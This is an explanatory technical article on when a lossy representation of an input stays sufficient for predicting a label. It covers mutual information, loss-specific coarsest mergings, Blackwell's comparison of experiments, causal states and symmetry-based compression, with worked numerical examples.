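# When a Lossy Representation of an Input Keeps Everything Needed to Predict a Label

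## What it means for a representation to lose nothing about the label

A representation of an input is a value computed from it and used in its place. An insurer may keep a customer's age in years and drop the date of birth. A spam filter may count how often each word occurs in an email and ignore the order of the words. Both representations are lossy because different inputs can have the same value, so the value alone doesn't always identify the input. Often this does no harm when the job is to predict a label, such as whether the customer will make a claim or whether the email is spam. Some lossy representations allow predictions exactly as good as those from the full input, while others make the predictions worse.

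R. A. Fisher wrote in 1922 that "the objective of statistical methods is the reduction of data", and he called a summary "sufficient" if it keeps all the relevant information. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, applies that idea to regression, where the aim is to shrink a long list of predictors without hurting the prediction. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to neural networks. For instance, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Dimension Reduction for Supervised Representation Learning*, train networks to produce sufficient representations of images and other complex data.

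X is the input, Y is the label and T is the representation. In the simplest case, T is a function of X, and it merges all inputs that it sends to the same value into one cell. T may also contain randomness of its own, as long as that randomness is unrelated to the label. The label distribution, p(y|x), gives the probability of each label y when the input is x.

### A running example

Take six inputs, a to f, all equally likely, and a label that is either 0 or 1.

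| Input | Probability that Y = 1 | Best guess | Probability that the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| c | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| d | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| e | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| f | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column averages 0.20, so the lowest possible error rate is 20%. This error is unavoidable because the labels are noisy. For example, input c has label 1 in 55% of cases and label 0 in the rest. Without the input, the best guess is always 1, since label 1 has an overall probability of 3.2/6, or about 0.533. That guess would be wrong about 47% of the time.

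### Measuring information in bits

The error rate is a blunt instrument, and information theory supplies a finer one. Its basic quantity is entropy,

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

which measures how uncertain a random quantity is, in bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain it through the game of twenty questions: the smallest average number of yes-or-no questions that pins down X always lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. Six equally likely inputs have H(X) = log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, and the best questioning strategy needs 2.67 questions on average. The label in the example has H(Y) = 0.997 bits, almost as uncertain as a fair coin.

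The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X=x) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. H(Y|X=x) is 0.286 bits when x is a or b, 0.993 bits when x is c or d, and 0.469 bits when x is e or f, so H(Y|X) is 0.583 bits.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)).

It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. (It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) generally differ.)

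Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the divergence between the true joint distribution p(x,y) and the distribution p(x)p(y) that would hold if X and Y were independent. For a label with finitely many values it also equals a difference of entropies, which is usually the easier way to compute it:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.997 − 0.583 = 0.414 bits.

So the input removes a little over two fifths of the uncertainty about the label.

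Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|T) = Σ p(t) I(X;Y|T=t), is the information X still carries about Y once T is known. It is the average of the mutual information within each cell, weighted by the cell's probability.

These quantities obey a chain rule, which allows one to count the information in a pair of variables in either order:

I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

Because T comes from X and from nothing else related to the label, it adds nothing for someone who has X, and I(T;Y|X) = 0. What remains is

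I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T).

The right-hand side is never negative, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). This is the data-processing inequality, and it means that no computation on the input can increase the input's information about the label. The difference I(X;Y|T), written ε, is the information deficit, which is the information about the label that X contains and T lacks.

### Three equivalent conditions

A representation T is sufficient for the label Y when any one of the following holds, and each of them implies the other two:

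- p(y|t) = p(y|x) for almost every input x, where t is the value that T gives to x;
- Y is independent of X given T;
- I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have total probability zero. An input that never occurs cannot spoil anything.

X and Y are independent given T exactly when p(y|x,t) = p(y|t). Since t adds nothing about the label once x is known, p(y|x,t) = p(y|x), so independence is equivalent to p(y|x) = p(y|t). It is also equivalent to the information condition, because the equation above gives I(X;Y) − I(T;Y) = I(X;Y|T), and this conditional mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given T. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, take I(X;Y|T) = 0 as the definition and derive the equality of the two mutual informations in the same way.

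The information condition gives a single number to check, and the independence condition can be tested statistically. The equality of label distributions is the most concrete condition, and it also explains why sufficiency matters for prediction. Whatever the penalty for wrong predictions, the best prediction for an input x depends on x only through p(y|x). If T preserves that distribution, a rule that uses only T can make the same prediction as the best rule that uses X, for every input.

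*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) states the same condition in terms of a lookup table. T is sufficient when a fixed table, indexed by t alone, returns the correct label distribution p(y|x) for almost every input x. The label distribution is therefore itself a sufficient representation, because when t is the list of probabilities p(y|x), the table can return t unchanged.

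Sufficiency is a guarantee about the best possible prediction rule, not about any particular classifier. Huang and colleagues point out that a sufficient representation stays sufficient after any one-to-one mapping of its values. Encrypting an input with a fixed key is such a mapping, so the encrypted input is sufficient, but a small classifier trained on it would very likely learn nothing.

### An exact merging and an inexact one

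Suppose T merges a and b, two of the six inputs, and leaves the other four separate. Both a and b have P(Y=1|x) = 0.95, so the merged cell has P(Y=1|t) = 0.95. Every input keeps its label distribution, so I(T;Y) is still 0.414 bits and the merging is exact.

Merging b with c instead loses information about Y. The merged cell contains two equally likely inputs, one with P(Y=1|x) = 0.95 and the other with P(Y=1|x) = 0.55, so P(Y=1|t) = 0.75, which is wrong for both. Learning which input occurred would still change the forecast to 0.95 or 0.55, so I(X;Y|T) is positive. I(T;Y) falls to 0.357 bits. The best error rate stays at 20% because the best guess is 1 for both b and c, so this T is sufficient for the error rate but not sufficient in general.

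### Noisy labels and inputs that nobody can recover

A sufficient representation need not determine the label. With a and b merged, the best rule is still wrong 20% of the time, and H(Y|T) is 0.583 bits, the same as H(Y|X). Sufficiency requires only that T be as informative about the label as X is, even if X is uninformative. If the label were a fair coin toss unrelated to the input, a representation that sent every input to the same value would be sufficient.

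T can also be sufficient when X cannot be reconstructed from it. Suppose T merges the inputs in pairs, {a,b}, {c,d} and {e,f}. This T is sufficient by the same argument as before. Its entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, against 2.585 for the input, so it loses one bit, none of which concerned the label. Anyone guessing the input from T will be right only half the time.

Much more drastic reductions can be exact too. Suppose the input is a long vector of measurements from one of two normally distributed populations that share a covariance matrix and differ only in their means, and the label is the population. Cook notes that Fisher's linear discriminant function, a single weighted sum of the measurements, is then a sufficient reduction, even though the populations overlap and nobody can classify every case correctly. The reduction can also be nonlinear. In another of Cook's examples, the populations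 have the same mean and differ only in their spread along one direction, so the square of the measurement along that direction is enough.

A sufficient representation also need not discard any information. The trivial choice T = X is always sufficient, as Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025) observe in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*. They study representations that should hide a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. When the label depends on that attribute, sufficiency and concealment conflict, and their method has to trade one for the other.

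The information a sufficient representation can drop depends on the label. Federici and colleagues prove that if a representation discards any information about a discrete input, there is some label that the input has information about but the representation does not. For example, define a new label that is 1 for a, c and e (the first member of each pair) and 0 for b, d and f. The input determines this label, so it holds one bit of information about it. The merged representation keeps everything about the old label but holds zero bits about the new one, because each pair contains one input labeled 1 and one labeled 0.

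### Fisher's sufficient statistic

Fisher's notion of sufficiency concerns summaries of data used to estimate a model's unknown parameter θ, rather than to predict a label. A statistic T is sufficient in this sense if the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. The standard example is a coin of unknown bias tossed n times. The number of heads is sufficient because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so once that number is known, the order of the tosses carries no evidence about the bias.

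In practice, one recognises a sufficient statistic by factorising the probability of the data x. A statistic T is sufficient if and only if this probability can be written as g(T(x), θ) · h(x), where h does not involve θ.

Cook shows that the definition of sufficiency for a label becomes Fisher's definition of sufficiency for a parameter when the data replace the input and the parameter replaces the label. *WaterVIB* (2026), on learning representations of watermarks, starts from Fisher's definition and then moves to the equality of mutual informations. That step requires the target to be a random variable with its own distribution. A label always has one, but a parameter may be just a fixed unknown number, and Polyanskiy and Wu stress that Fisher's definition puts no distribution on θ. The information version of Fisher's definition therefore requires I(θ;T) = I(θ;X) for every possible distribution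 on θ, whereas sufficiency for a label involves a single joint distribution of X and Y.

The running example shows how far apart the two can come. Suppose that a statistician does not know the six probabilities and sets out to estimate them from n recorded pairs of input and label, with a model that leaves all six free. Let n_x be the number of times input x occurs and k_x the number of those occasions on which the label is 1. The probability of the whole record is

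(1/6)ⁿ · Π θ_x^(k_x) · (1 − θ_x)^(n_x − k_x),

with the product running over the six inputs. By the factorisation rule the twelve counts are a sufficient statistic for the six unknown probabilities, and the statistician can forget the order of the records. The counts for a and b have to stay separate, though, because the model allows the two probabilities to differ. Pooling them would destroy the evidence on whether they do.

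If the probabilities are those in the table, merging a with b loses nothing needed to predict the label of one new input, but it does lose information, in Fisher's sense, when the probabilities have to be estimated from data.

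## Finding the coarsest merging that a given loss function allows

In the running example, merging b with c reduced the information about the label but left the lowest possible error rate at 20%. How much we can merge without harm therefore depends on how we penalize wrong predictions.

A loss function ℓ(q, y) is the penalty for predicting q when the label is y. Under zero-one loss, the prediction is a single label and the penalty is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the average penalty is the error rate. Under squared loss, the prediction and the label are numbers and the penalty is (q − y)². Under log loss, the prediction is a probability distribution over the labels and the penalty is log₂ (1/q(y)), which is large when the predicted probability of the actual label is small.

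Anyone who knows p(y|x) for every input can find the coarsest harmless merging in three steps:

1. Choose the loss function.
2. For each input x, find the optimal prediction q*(x), the one with the smallest expected penalty L(q, x) = Σ p(y|x) ℓ(q, y).
3. Put two inputs in the same cell if their optimal predictions agree, and in different cells if they do not.

For the six inputs of the running example, the steps give the following.

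| Loss function | q* for a, b | q* for c, d | q* for e, f | Cells | Entropy of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 | 1 | 0 | {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} | 0.918 bits |
| Squared | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.10 | {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} | 1.585 bits |
| Log | 95% for label 1 | 55% for label 1 | 10% for label 1 | {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} | 1.585 bits |

Guessing the label doesn't require distinguishing a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.55, but stating the label's probability does.

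*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) works out this construction in general. A representation T is sufficient for a loss function if some rule that uses only T does as well under that loss as the best rule that uses X.

### Why nothing coarser works

Let g be any rule that sees only T, and write t(x) for the value that T gives to x. The excess risk of g, meaning its average penalty minus that of the best rule that sees X, is

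Σ p(x) [ L(g(t(x)), x) − L(q*(x), x) ].

No bracket can be negative, because q*(x) has the smallest expected penalty at x. The sum is therefore zero only if the bracket is zero for every input that occurs. If each input has only one optimal prediction, a zero bracket means g(t(x)) = q*(x). Since g makes the same prediction for all inputs in a cell of T, their optimal predictions must agree.

So every cell of a sufficient T lies inside one of the cells that the three steps produce. The three-step merging is also sufficient, because each of its cells determines the optimal prediction. It is therefore the coarsest sufficient representation for that loss function, and it is unique apart from the names of the cells. Sevetlidis proves the same for continuous inputs, except on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

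The running example shows the problem with merging beyond that point. Suppose T merges c with e. The best guess is 1 for c and 0 for e, but a rule that uses only T must make the same guess for both. The better choice is 0, which still raises the error rate from 20% to 21.7%.

Splitting cells, by contrast, never increases excess risk. The full input, the three-cell merging and the two-cell merging all reach an error rate of 20%. Excess risk can therefore show that a representation has merged too much, but, as Sevetlidis notes, it cannot distinguish the coarsest sufficient representation from finer ones.

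### What to keep under each loss function

For the common loss functions, algebra gives the optimal prediction once and for all.

| Loss function | Optimal prediction | Two inputs can share a cell if they have the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | the likeliest class | likeliest class |
| Squared | the conditional mean E[Y\|x] | conditional mean |
| Absolute, \|q − y\| | a median of p(y\|x) | median |
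| Log | p(y\|x) | label distribution |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule | p(y\|x) | label distribution |

Under zero-one loss, the expected penalty for guessing q is 1 − p(q|x), which is smallest for the likeliest class. Under squared loss, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

E[(q − Y)² | x] = (q − E[Y|x])² + Var(Y|x).

The variance does not depend on q, so the best q is the conditional mean. Log loss splits in a similar way:

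Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/q(y)) = H(Y|X=x) + D(p(·|x) ‖ q).

The divergence is zero only when q equals p(·|x), so the optimal prediction is the whole label distribution. A representation is therefore sufficient for log loss exactly when it is sufficient outright. Strictly proper scoring rules are penalties for probability forecasts whose expected value is minimized only at the true distribution, so they lead to the same cells as log loss.

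Squared loss (also called Brier loss when the label is 0 or 1) and log loss gave the same cells in the running example because the mean of a 0-or-1 label is the probability of a 1. With more label values, the cells can differ. Suppose an insurer predicts the number of claims, and one kind of customer always makes exactly one claim, while another makes none or two with equal probability. Both have a mean of one claim, so the insurer can merge them under squared loss. Merging them raises the lowest achievable expected loss under log loss, and also under zero-one loss, because "one claim" is always right for the first kind and never right for the second. So zero-one loss doesn't always allow more merging than squared loss. In general, the log-loss cells are at least as fine as those of any other loss function, since every optimal prediction depends on x only through p(y|x).

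### Ties

The proof relied on each input having a single optimal prediction. When some inputs have several, Sevetlidis shows that the inputs in a cell need only have one in common, rather than the same set. If predictions 1 and 2 are both optimal for one input and only 1 is optimal for another, the two inputs can share a cell, because a rule can predict 1 for both.

Ties can make the coarsest merging non-unique. Suppose the probability for c and d were 0.50 instead of 0.55. Either guess would then be optimal for them under zero-one loss, so both could join a and b, both could join e and f, or one could join each pair. Each of these mergings has two cells, and none is coarser than the others. Combining any two of them would put a and e in the same cell.

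One can still look for the merging whose cells have the smallest entropy, by assigning each input one of its optimal predictions so that the assigned predictions have as little entropy as possible. *Minimum Entropy Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Cardinal, Fiorini and Joret, 2010) surveys this problem, called minimum entropy set cover, for equally likely elements. The greedy method repeatedly takes the prediction that is optimal for the most remaining inputs, makes those inputs a cell and removes them. The resulting entropy is always within log₂ e ≈ 1.443 bits of the minimum, and guaranteeing any smaller gap is NP-hard. This guarantee is nearly useless for a problem with six inputs but good for an input with hundreds of bits.

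A randomized T can be smaller still if size is measured by I(X;T), the information T holds about the input. In the modified example, let T be the guess, with a fair coin deciding the guess for c and d. T has 1 bit of entropy, but a third of a bit of that comes from the coin, so I(X;T) = 0.667 bits, compared with 0.918 bits for the best merging without randomness. Without ties, randomness gives no such gain, as a later theorem shows.

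### An exact calculation with three representations

Sevetlidis analyzed three representations of one input, using a distribution simple enough to sum by hand. The input consists of a sign S (+1 or −1), a level from 1 to 5 (Sevetlidis's T), and an irrelevant value U with seven possibilities, all independent and uniformly distributed. When the sign is positive, the probabilities of label 1 at levels 1 through 5 are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. When it is negative, they are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05.

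The most likely label depends only on the sign S, so S alone is the coarsest sufficient representation for zero-one loss. The ten probabilities all differ, so the coarsest sufficient representation for log loss is the pair of sign and level. Sevetlidis gives the log losses in nats, which use natural logarithms (one nat is 1.443 bits).

| Representation | Cells | Best error rate | Best log loss | Log loss after fitting to 10,000 examples |
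|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 25% | 0.5623 | 0.5624 |
| S and level | 10 | 25% | 0.5038 | 0.5043 |
| S, level and U | 70 | 25% | 0.5038 | 0.5073 |

The error rates are equal because all three representations contain the sign. Dropping the level raises log loss by 0.0585 nats, because a rule given only a positive sign must assign a probability of 75% to inputs whose true probabilities run from 55% to 95%. Adding U changes nothing in the exact calculation.

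The last column shows the benefit of removing U. Sevetlidis fitted a predictor to 10,000 examples on top of each representation, and the 70-cell one did slightly worse than the 10-cell one because its predictor has to estimate more probabilities from the same data. The difference is about as large as theory predicts. Estimating one probability in each of k cells from n examples adds roughly k/(2n) nats to the loss, which is 0.0035 for 70 cells and 0.0005 for 10. Sevetlidis also trained neural networks on noisy observations from this distribution and used probes to see which variables their representations kept.

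### How many bits the coarsest representation holds

Counting cells is a crude measure of size, since a cell may hold nearly all of the probability or almost none of it. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, gives the answer in bits. If each input has a unique optimal prediction, every representation T that is sufficient for the loss function satisfies

I(X;T) ≥ H(q*(X)).

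A sufficient representation T must hold at least as much information about the input X as the entropy of the optimal prediction q*(X). It holds exactly that much if and only if T depends on X only through q*(X).

Since q*(X) is a function of X, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;T) ≥ I(q*(X);T). Since T is sufficient, q*(X) is also a function of T, so I(q*(X);T) = H(q*(X)). Therefore I(X;T) ≥ H(q*(X)). The argument also covers randomized representations, so randomization can save bits only where there are ties.

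Nikolaou's example has an input of 19 bits. Three of them encode a number Z from 0 to 7, and the other 16 are random bits unrelated to the label. The label is 1 when Z is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, except that noise flips it with probability 0.2 when Z is even and 0.1 when Z is odd. To reach the best possible error rate, 15%, a representation needs only one bit, which records whether Z is at least 4. To minimize log loss, it needs a second bit recording whether Z is even, because the probability of a flip depends on that. A model that outputs Z is sufficient for both loss functions, but it holds two bits more than necessary for guessing the label and one more than necessary for predicting the label's probability.

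Even the smallest sufficient representation usually holds more information about the input than about the label. In Nikolaou's example, the input has 0.405 bits of information about the label, and T needs two bits to keep all of it. In the running example, the three-cell representation holds 1.585 bits about the input to keep 0.414 bits about the label.

It is natural to hope for a representation that keeps everything about the label and nothing else, so that

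I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = I(X;Y).

Two earlier papers by Nikolaou took as the ideal a representation T that keeps all the information the input X has about the label Y and nothing else, under the name lossless maximal compression. The 2026 paper withdraws this ideal because such a representation rarely exists when labels are noisy. Suppose that T is a deterministic function of X. Then I(X;T) = H(T) and I(T;Y) = H(T) − H(T|Y), so the two are equal only if H(T|Y) = 0, meaning that the label determines T. If the label has two values, T must then be either constant or a renamed copy of the label. A constant keeps no information, so it qualifies only when the input has none about the label. A copy of the label can be a function of the input only if the input determines the label, which rules out noise.

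The three-cell representation of the running example fails in this way. Someone who learns that the label was 1 still cannot tell whether the input came from {a,b}, {c,d} or {e,f}. On average, knowing the label leaves about 1.17 bits of uncertainty about the cell.

There are exceptions when the label has more than two values. Suppose the label is one of the four suits of cards and the input reveals only the suit's colour, with the two suits of that colour equally likely. The label is noisy, yet the colour holds exactly one bit about the input and exactly one bit about the label, which is all the information the input has about the label. This works because the label itself reveals the colour. The exact equality fails once noise can move a label from one cell to another, as it does in most real problems.

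### Demanding the same performance on every decision problem

People often choose a representation before they know what decisions it will serve. The strictest response is to require that it do as well as the input on every decision problem, and statisticians worked out the theory of this requirement in the 1950s. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, starts from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's definition, under which experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for every possible risk function, A can attain any risk that B can. An experiment here is any source of evidence about an unknown state.

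Blackwell's theorem replaces this endless list of decision problems with a single condition. A is at least as good as B in all of them exactly when someone who sees only the outcome of A can imitate B by passing that outcome through a random process that has no access to the state. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) call such a process a garbling in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. One direction is easy, since anyone who can imitate B can apply any rule designed for B. It is much harder to prove the converse, that if no garbling exists, B does better than A in some decision problem. Sherman and Stein proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. *On Experiments* (2025) streamlines the proofs and uses linear programming to calculate the deficiency of one experiment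 relative to another, a measure of how far it falls short.

Here the unknown state is the label, and both X and T are experiments on it. X is always at least as good as T, because T comes from X. T is as good as X only if someone who sees only T can generate a fake input that has the right distribution for each label. If T is sufficient, they can do this by drawing an input from p(x|t). Conversely, suppose T can be garbled in this way. The fake input then has as much information about the label as X does, and by the data-processing inequality it has no more than T does, so I(T;Y) ≥ I(X;Y). Since T comes from X, the two must be equal, and T is sufficient.

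So if T keeps everything in X that matters for log loss, it also keeps everything that matters for any other decision problem. This depends on T being computed from X. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains how Blackwell's condition differs from sufficiency for two experiments in general. Blackwell's condition requires only that some garbling of one experiment reproduce the other, whereas sufficiency is a property of the actual joint distribution of a statistic and its data.

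The two-cell representation of the running example is sufficient for the error rate, but not if wrongly predicting 1 has a loss of 2 and wrongly predicting 0 has a loss of 1. Under this loss, predicting 1 is better only when its probability is above 2/3. The best predictions are 1 for a and b and 0 for the other four inputs, with an average loss of 0.25. A rule that sees only the cells {a,b,c,d} and {e,f} must make the same prediction for a, b, c and d, so its average loss is at least 0.367. The coarsest sufficient representation for this loss is {a,b}, {c,d,e,f}, which is not sufficient for the error rate because the lowest error rate it allows is 23.3% instead of 20%.

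Neither of these two-cell representations is better than the other in Blackwell's sense, and the amount of information each carries about the label does not determine which one to use. {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} carries slightly more, 0.300 bits against 0.295, but does worse when false positives count double. Rauh and colleagues give an example with a larger gap, in which an unknown state can be 0, 1 or 2. The decision-maker earns 1 for correctly betting on state 1 or state 2 and can earn nothing in state 0. A signal carrying 0.656 bits about the state gives expected earnings of 0.375, while one carrying only 0.311 bits gives 0.5. Much of the first signal's information is about whether the state is 0, which does not help with this bet.

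The same paper also shows that coarse-graining the unknown state, by merging its values before the signal is generated, can make a channel better for some decisions. This does not contradict the results above, because it corresponds to merging labels. A lossy representation instead merges values of the signal, which can never help.

### When the loss function is known only roughly

A representation commonly has to serve a family of loss functions, rather than just one or all of them. Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions*, use the example of a retailer who forecasts the demand for an item in each store. The item sells for $1, the wholesale price is c, and stocking an amount s when demand is y gives a loss of c·s − min(s, y). Adding stock lowers the expected loss as long as the probability of selling it exceeds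 c, so the best amount is the one that demand exceeds with probability exactly c. If c is fixed, the retailer can merge all stores that have the same best amount. If c changes from day to day and can take any value between 0 and 1, the best amounts for all prices together determine the whole distribution of demand, so the retailer can merge only stores with the same distribution.

When a label is 0 or 1, its whole distribution given x is a single number, the true probability P(Y=1|x). *Omnipredictors* (2021) builds on this. The true probability can be adjusted to minimise any loss function without looking at the data again. In the running example, the adjustment is a threshold, at 1/2 for the error rate and at 2/3 when false positives count double.

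If a label can be any number between 0 and 1, its distribution may have no finite description, but a family of loss functions may allow a shorter summary. Gopalan and colleagues call a set of averages, such as the mean of Y or of Y², sufficient for a family if it determines a near-optimal action for every loss function in the family. For the losses (q − y)^p with p even, the first p moments of the label are enough. For loss functions that change at a bounded rate as the label changes, one can divide the interval into pieces of width δ and keep the probability of each piece, which takes 1/δ numbers and gives actions with expected loss within about δ of the best. If the loss functions are also convex, roughly 1/δ^(2/3) numbers suffice, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that this is the smallest possible number up to logarithmic factors. With δ = 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is about 100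 numbers instead of 1,000.

### Causal states

Physicists arrived at the same construction while trying to describe the structure of processes that unfold over time. In computational mechanics, the input is a process's entire past and the label is its entire future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same probability distribution over futures. Causal states are therefore the cells that the three-step procedure produces under log loss.

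Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, prove that the causal states are sufficient for predicting the future and that no equally predictive set of states has lower entropy. They also prove that any equally predictive set with the same entropy is identical to the causal states, except on pasts of total probability zero. Their argument uses entropy where the proof above used excess risk. If a state in another set combined pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be a mixture of two different distributions. The entropy of such a mixture is strictly larger than the average entropy of its parts, so that set would predict less well.

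The coarsest merging depends on how far ahead one has to predict, as well as on the loss function. Take a process that repeats 0, 0, 1 forever. Someone who has to predict only the next symbol needs two cells, "the next symbol is 0" and "the next symbol is 1". Someone who has to predict the whole future needs three, one for each position in the cycle. With two cells, the current cell and the next symbol don't always determine the next cell. If the process is in the cell "the next symbol is 0" and a 0 arrives, the following symbol could be 0 or 1, so a predictor would have to go back to the stored past. By contrast, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the current causal state and the next symbol always determine the next causal state, so a predictor can keep the state up to date without storing the past.

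The statistical complexity of a process is the entropy of its causal states. Nikolaou points out that this is the log-loss minimum H(q*(X)), with the past as X and the future as Y. Here too, a representation can hold more information than it conveys about the label. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the information the past has about the future is at most the statistical complexity, with equality only if the future reveals which causal state the process was in. *Optimal Causal Inference* (2007) describes a process as communicating a certain number of bits from past to future by storing a possibly larger number in the present.

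In a process where a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two causal states are "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". Their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the statistical complexity is 0.918 bits, but the past has only 0.252 bits of information about the future. The repeating cycle 0, 0, 1 has no noise, and both quantities are 1.585 bits.

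The construction does not require the past and the future to belong to the same process. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) describes causal states for predicting one process from another, such as the output of a communication channel from the sequence of its inputs.

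## Using symmetry and other known structure when the probabilities are unknown

The three-step construction needs p(y|x) for every input, which is unknown for most real inputs. A photograph typically occurs once in a dataset, with one label, which gives almost no evidence about the probabilities of the other labels. But people often know that certain changes to an input don't affect its label. For example, a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone brightens it. This knowledge can guarantee that a representation is sufficient even if every probability is unknown.

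### Equivalent inputs and maximal invariants

Write x ~ x′ if two inputs are equivalent. The relation has to hold in both directions, every input has to be equivalent to itself, and x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″ together have to imply x ~ x″. The relation then divides the inputs into classes. A label is invariant if equivalent inputs always have the same label distribution:

x ~ x′ implies p(y|x) = p(y|x′) for every y.

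A maximal invariant is a function M that gives each equivalence class its own value, so M(x) = M(x′) exactly when x ~ x′. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) list several in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*.

| Changes that do not affect the label distribution | A maximal invariant |
|---|---|
| Reordering a sequence of coin flips | the number of heads |
| Rotating a point about the origin | its distance from the origin |
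| Rescaling a vector by a positive factor | its direction |
| Renumbering the nodes of a graph | the graph with a standard numbering |
| Cropping, shifting or recolouring an image | the original, unaugmented image |

The last example works only if no two originals are equivalent to each other. If a dataset contains the same picture twice with different crops, the originals separate two inputs that belong in one class. They are still sufficient, but they keep more information than necessary.

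M(X) is sufficient for every invariant label. All inputs with M(x) = m lie in one class, so they have the same label distribution. Since p(y|m) is an average of these identical distributions, it equals p(y|x), which is the first of the three conditions for sufficiency. This argument doesn't depend on the values of the probabilities or on how often each input occurs (which matters when the data change, as a later section explains).

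The number of heads appeared earlier as Fisher's sufficient statistic for a coin's bias, but that result required all sequences with the same number of heads to be equally likely. Here, the flips can depend on each other in any way, as long as the label does not depend on their order.

In the running example, suppose we know only that a ~ b, c ~ d and e ~ f. Then the merging {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f} is sufficient, and we can find it without the table of probabilities. If we know only that a ~ b, we get five cells with an entropy of 2.25 bits, compared with 1.585 bits for the three cells. Assuming too little symmetry therefore keeps the representation sufficient but uses more bits than necessary.

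A maximal invariant can be finer than a particular label requires. If c and d also had probability 0.95, a representation could merge them with a and b, but we couldn't tell this from the symmetry alone. However, no coarser representation is enough to predict every invariant label, because the class itself is an invariant label, and predicting it requires distinguishing all the classes.

### The rate-invariance theorem

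Suppose that a representation T has to serve every invariant label, and that we tolerate an excess risk of at most δ bits under log loss on each of them. Dubois and colleagues prove that the smallest number of bits T can hold about the input is

Rate(δ) = H(M(X)) − δ,

or zero if δ is at least H(M(X)). Lossless prediction of all invariant labels therefore takes H(M(X)) bits, and each bit of tolerated loss saves exactly one bit. The rate is an average per input when one encodes many independent inputs together. The theorem assumes that M(X) has countably many values and finite entropy, which rounding to computer precision normally ensures.

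The first step of the proof is to find the worst label. The excess log loss for a label Y is the information deficit I(X;Y|T). An invariant label depends on X only through M(X), so this equals I(M(X);Y|T), which is at most H(M(X)|T). The label Y = M(X) attains that maximum. The hardest invariant label is therefore the name of the class, and T meets the requirement exactly when H(M(X)|T) ≤ δ. By the data-processing inequality,

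I(X;T) ≥ I(M(X);T) = H(M(X)) − H(M(X)|T) ≥ H(M(X)) − δ.

A simple scheme reaches this bound by sending the name of the class, but replacing it with a blank a fraction α = δ/H(M(X)) of the time. A blank leaves all H(M(X)) bits of uncertainty, so the average loss is δ and the message holds H(M(X)) − δ bits.

In the running example with three pairs, H(M(X)) is 1.585 bits. Tolerating 0.585 bits of loss reduces the representation to 1 bit, and it is then blank 37% of the time. The loss on the original label is 0.153 bits, because that label is much easier to predict than the class name. The theorem's bound covers the worst-case label, so it can overstate the loss for any particular label.

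For δ = 0, the answer is also H(M(X)) under zero-one loss and squared loss. Two cells could be merged under zero-one loss earlier because only one label had to be predicted. The theorem covers all invariant labels, including the class name, which has no noise and cannot be predicted perfectly without distinguishing every class. The one-for-one exchange between loss and bits is specific to log loss. Under squared loss, the relationship is logarithmic.

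### From n bits to about log n

A sequence of n independent fair coin flips has n bits of entropy. If the label does not depend on the order of the flips, the number of heads, K, predicts it as well as the full sequence does. K has n + 1 possible values, so its entropy is at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

A closer estimate comes from the normal approximation. K has variance n/4, and a normal distribution with variance σ² has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so

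H(K) ≈ ½ log₂(πen/2).

For 1,000 flips, H(K) is about 6.03 bits. The other 994 bits record only the order of the heads and tails. Making the sequence ten times longer adds just 1.66 bits to H(K).

Graphs allow a similar saving. A graph of 20 nodes with no symmetry of its own has 20! versions, one for each way of numbering the nodes. If the nodes are interchangeable and all numberings are equally likely, dropping the numbering saves log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits.

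### Experiments with learned compressors

In practice, people rarely have a formula for M, but they do have augmentations, random changes such as crops and rotations that should leave the label unchanged. Dubois and colleagues built two compressors that use them. Their variational invariant compressor is trained to reconstruct the original image from an augmented one, with a penalty for each bit it uses. Their second method skips the reconstruction and trains the representation so that a network can pick out, from a batch of encoded images, the one that comes from the same original as a given image.

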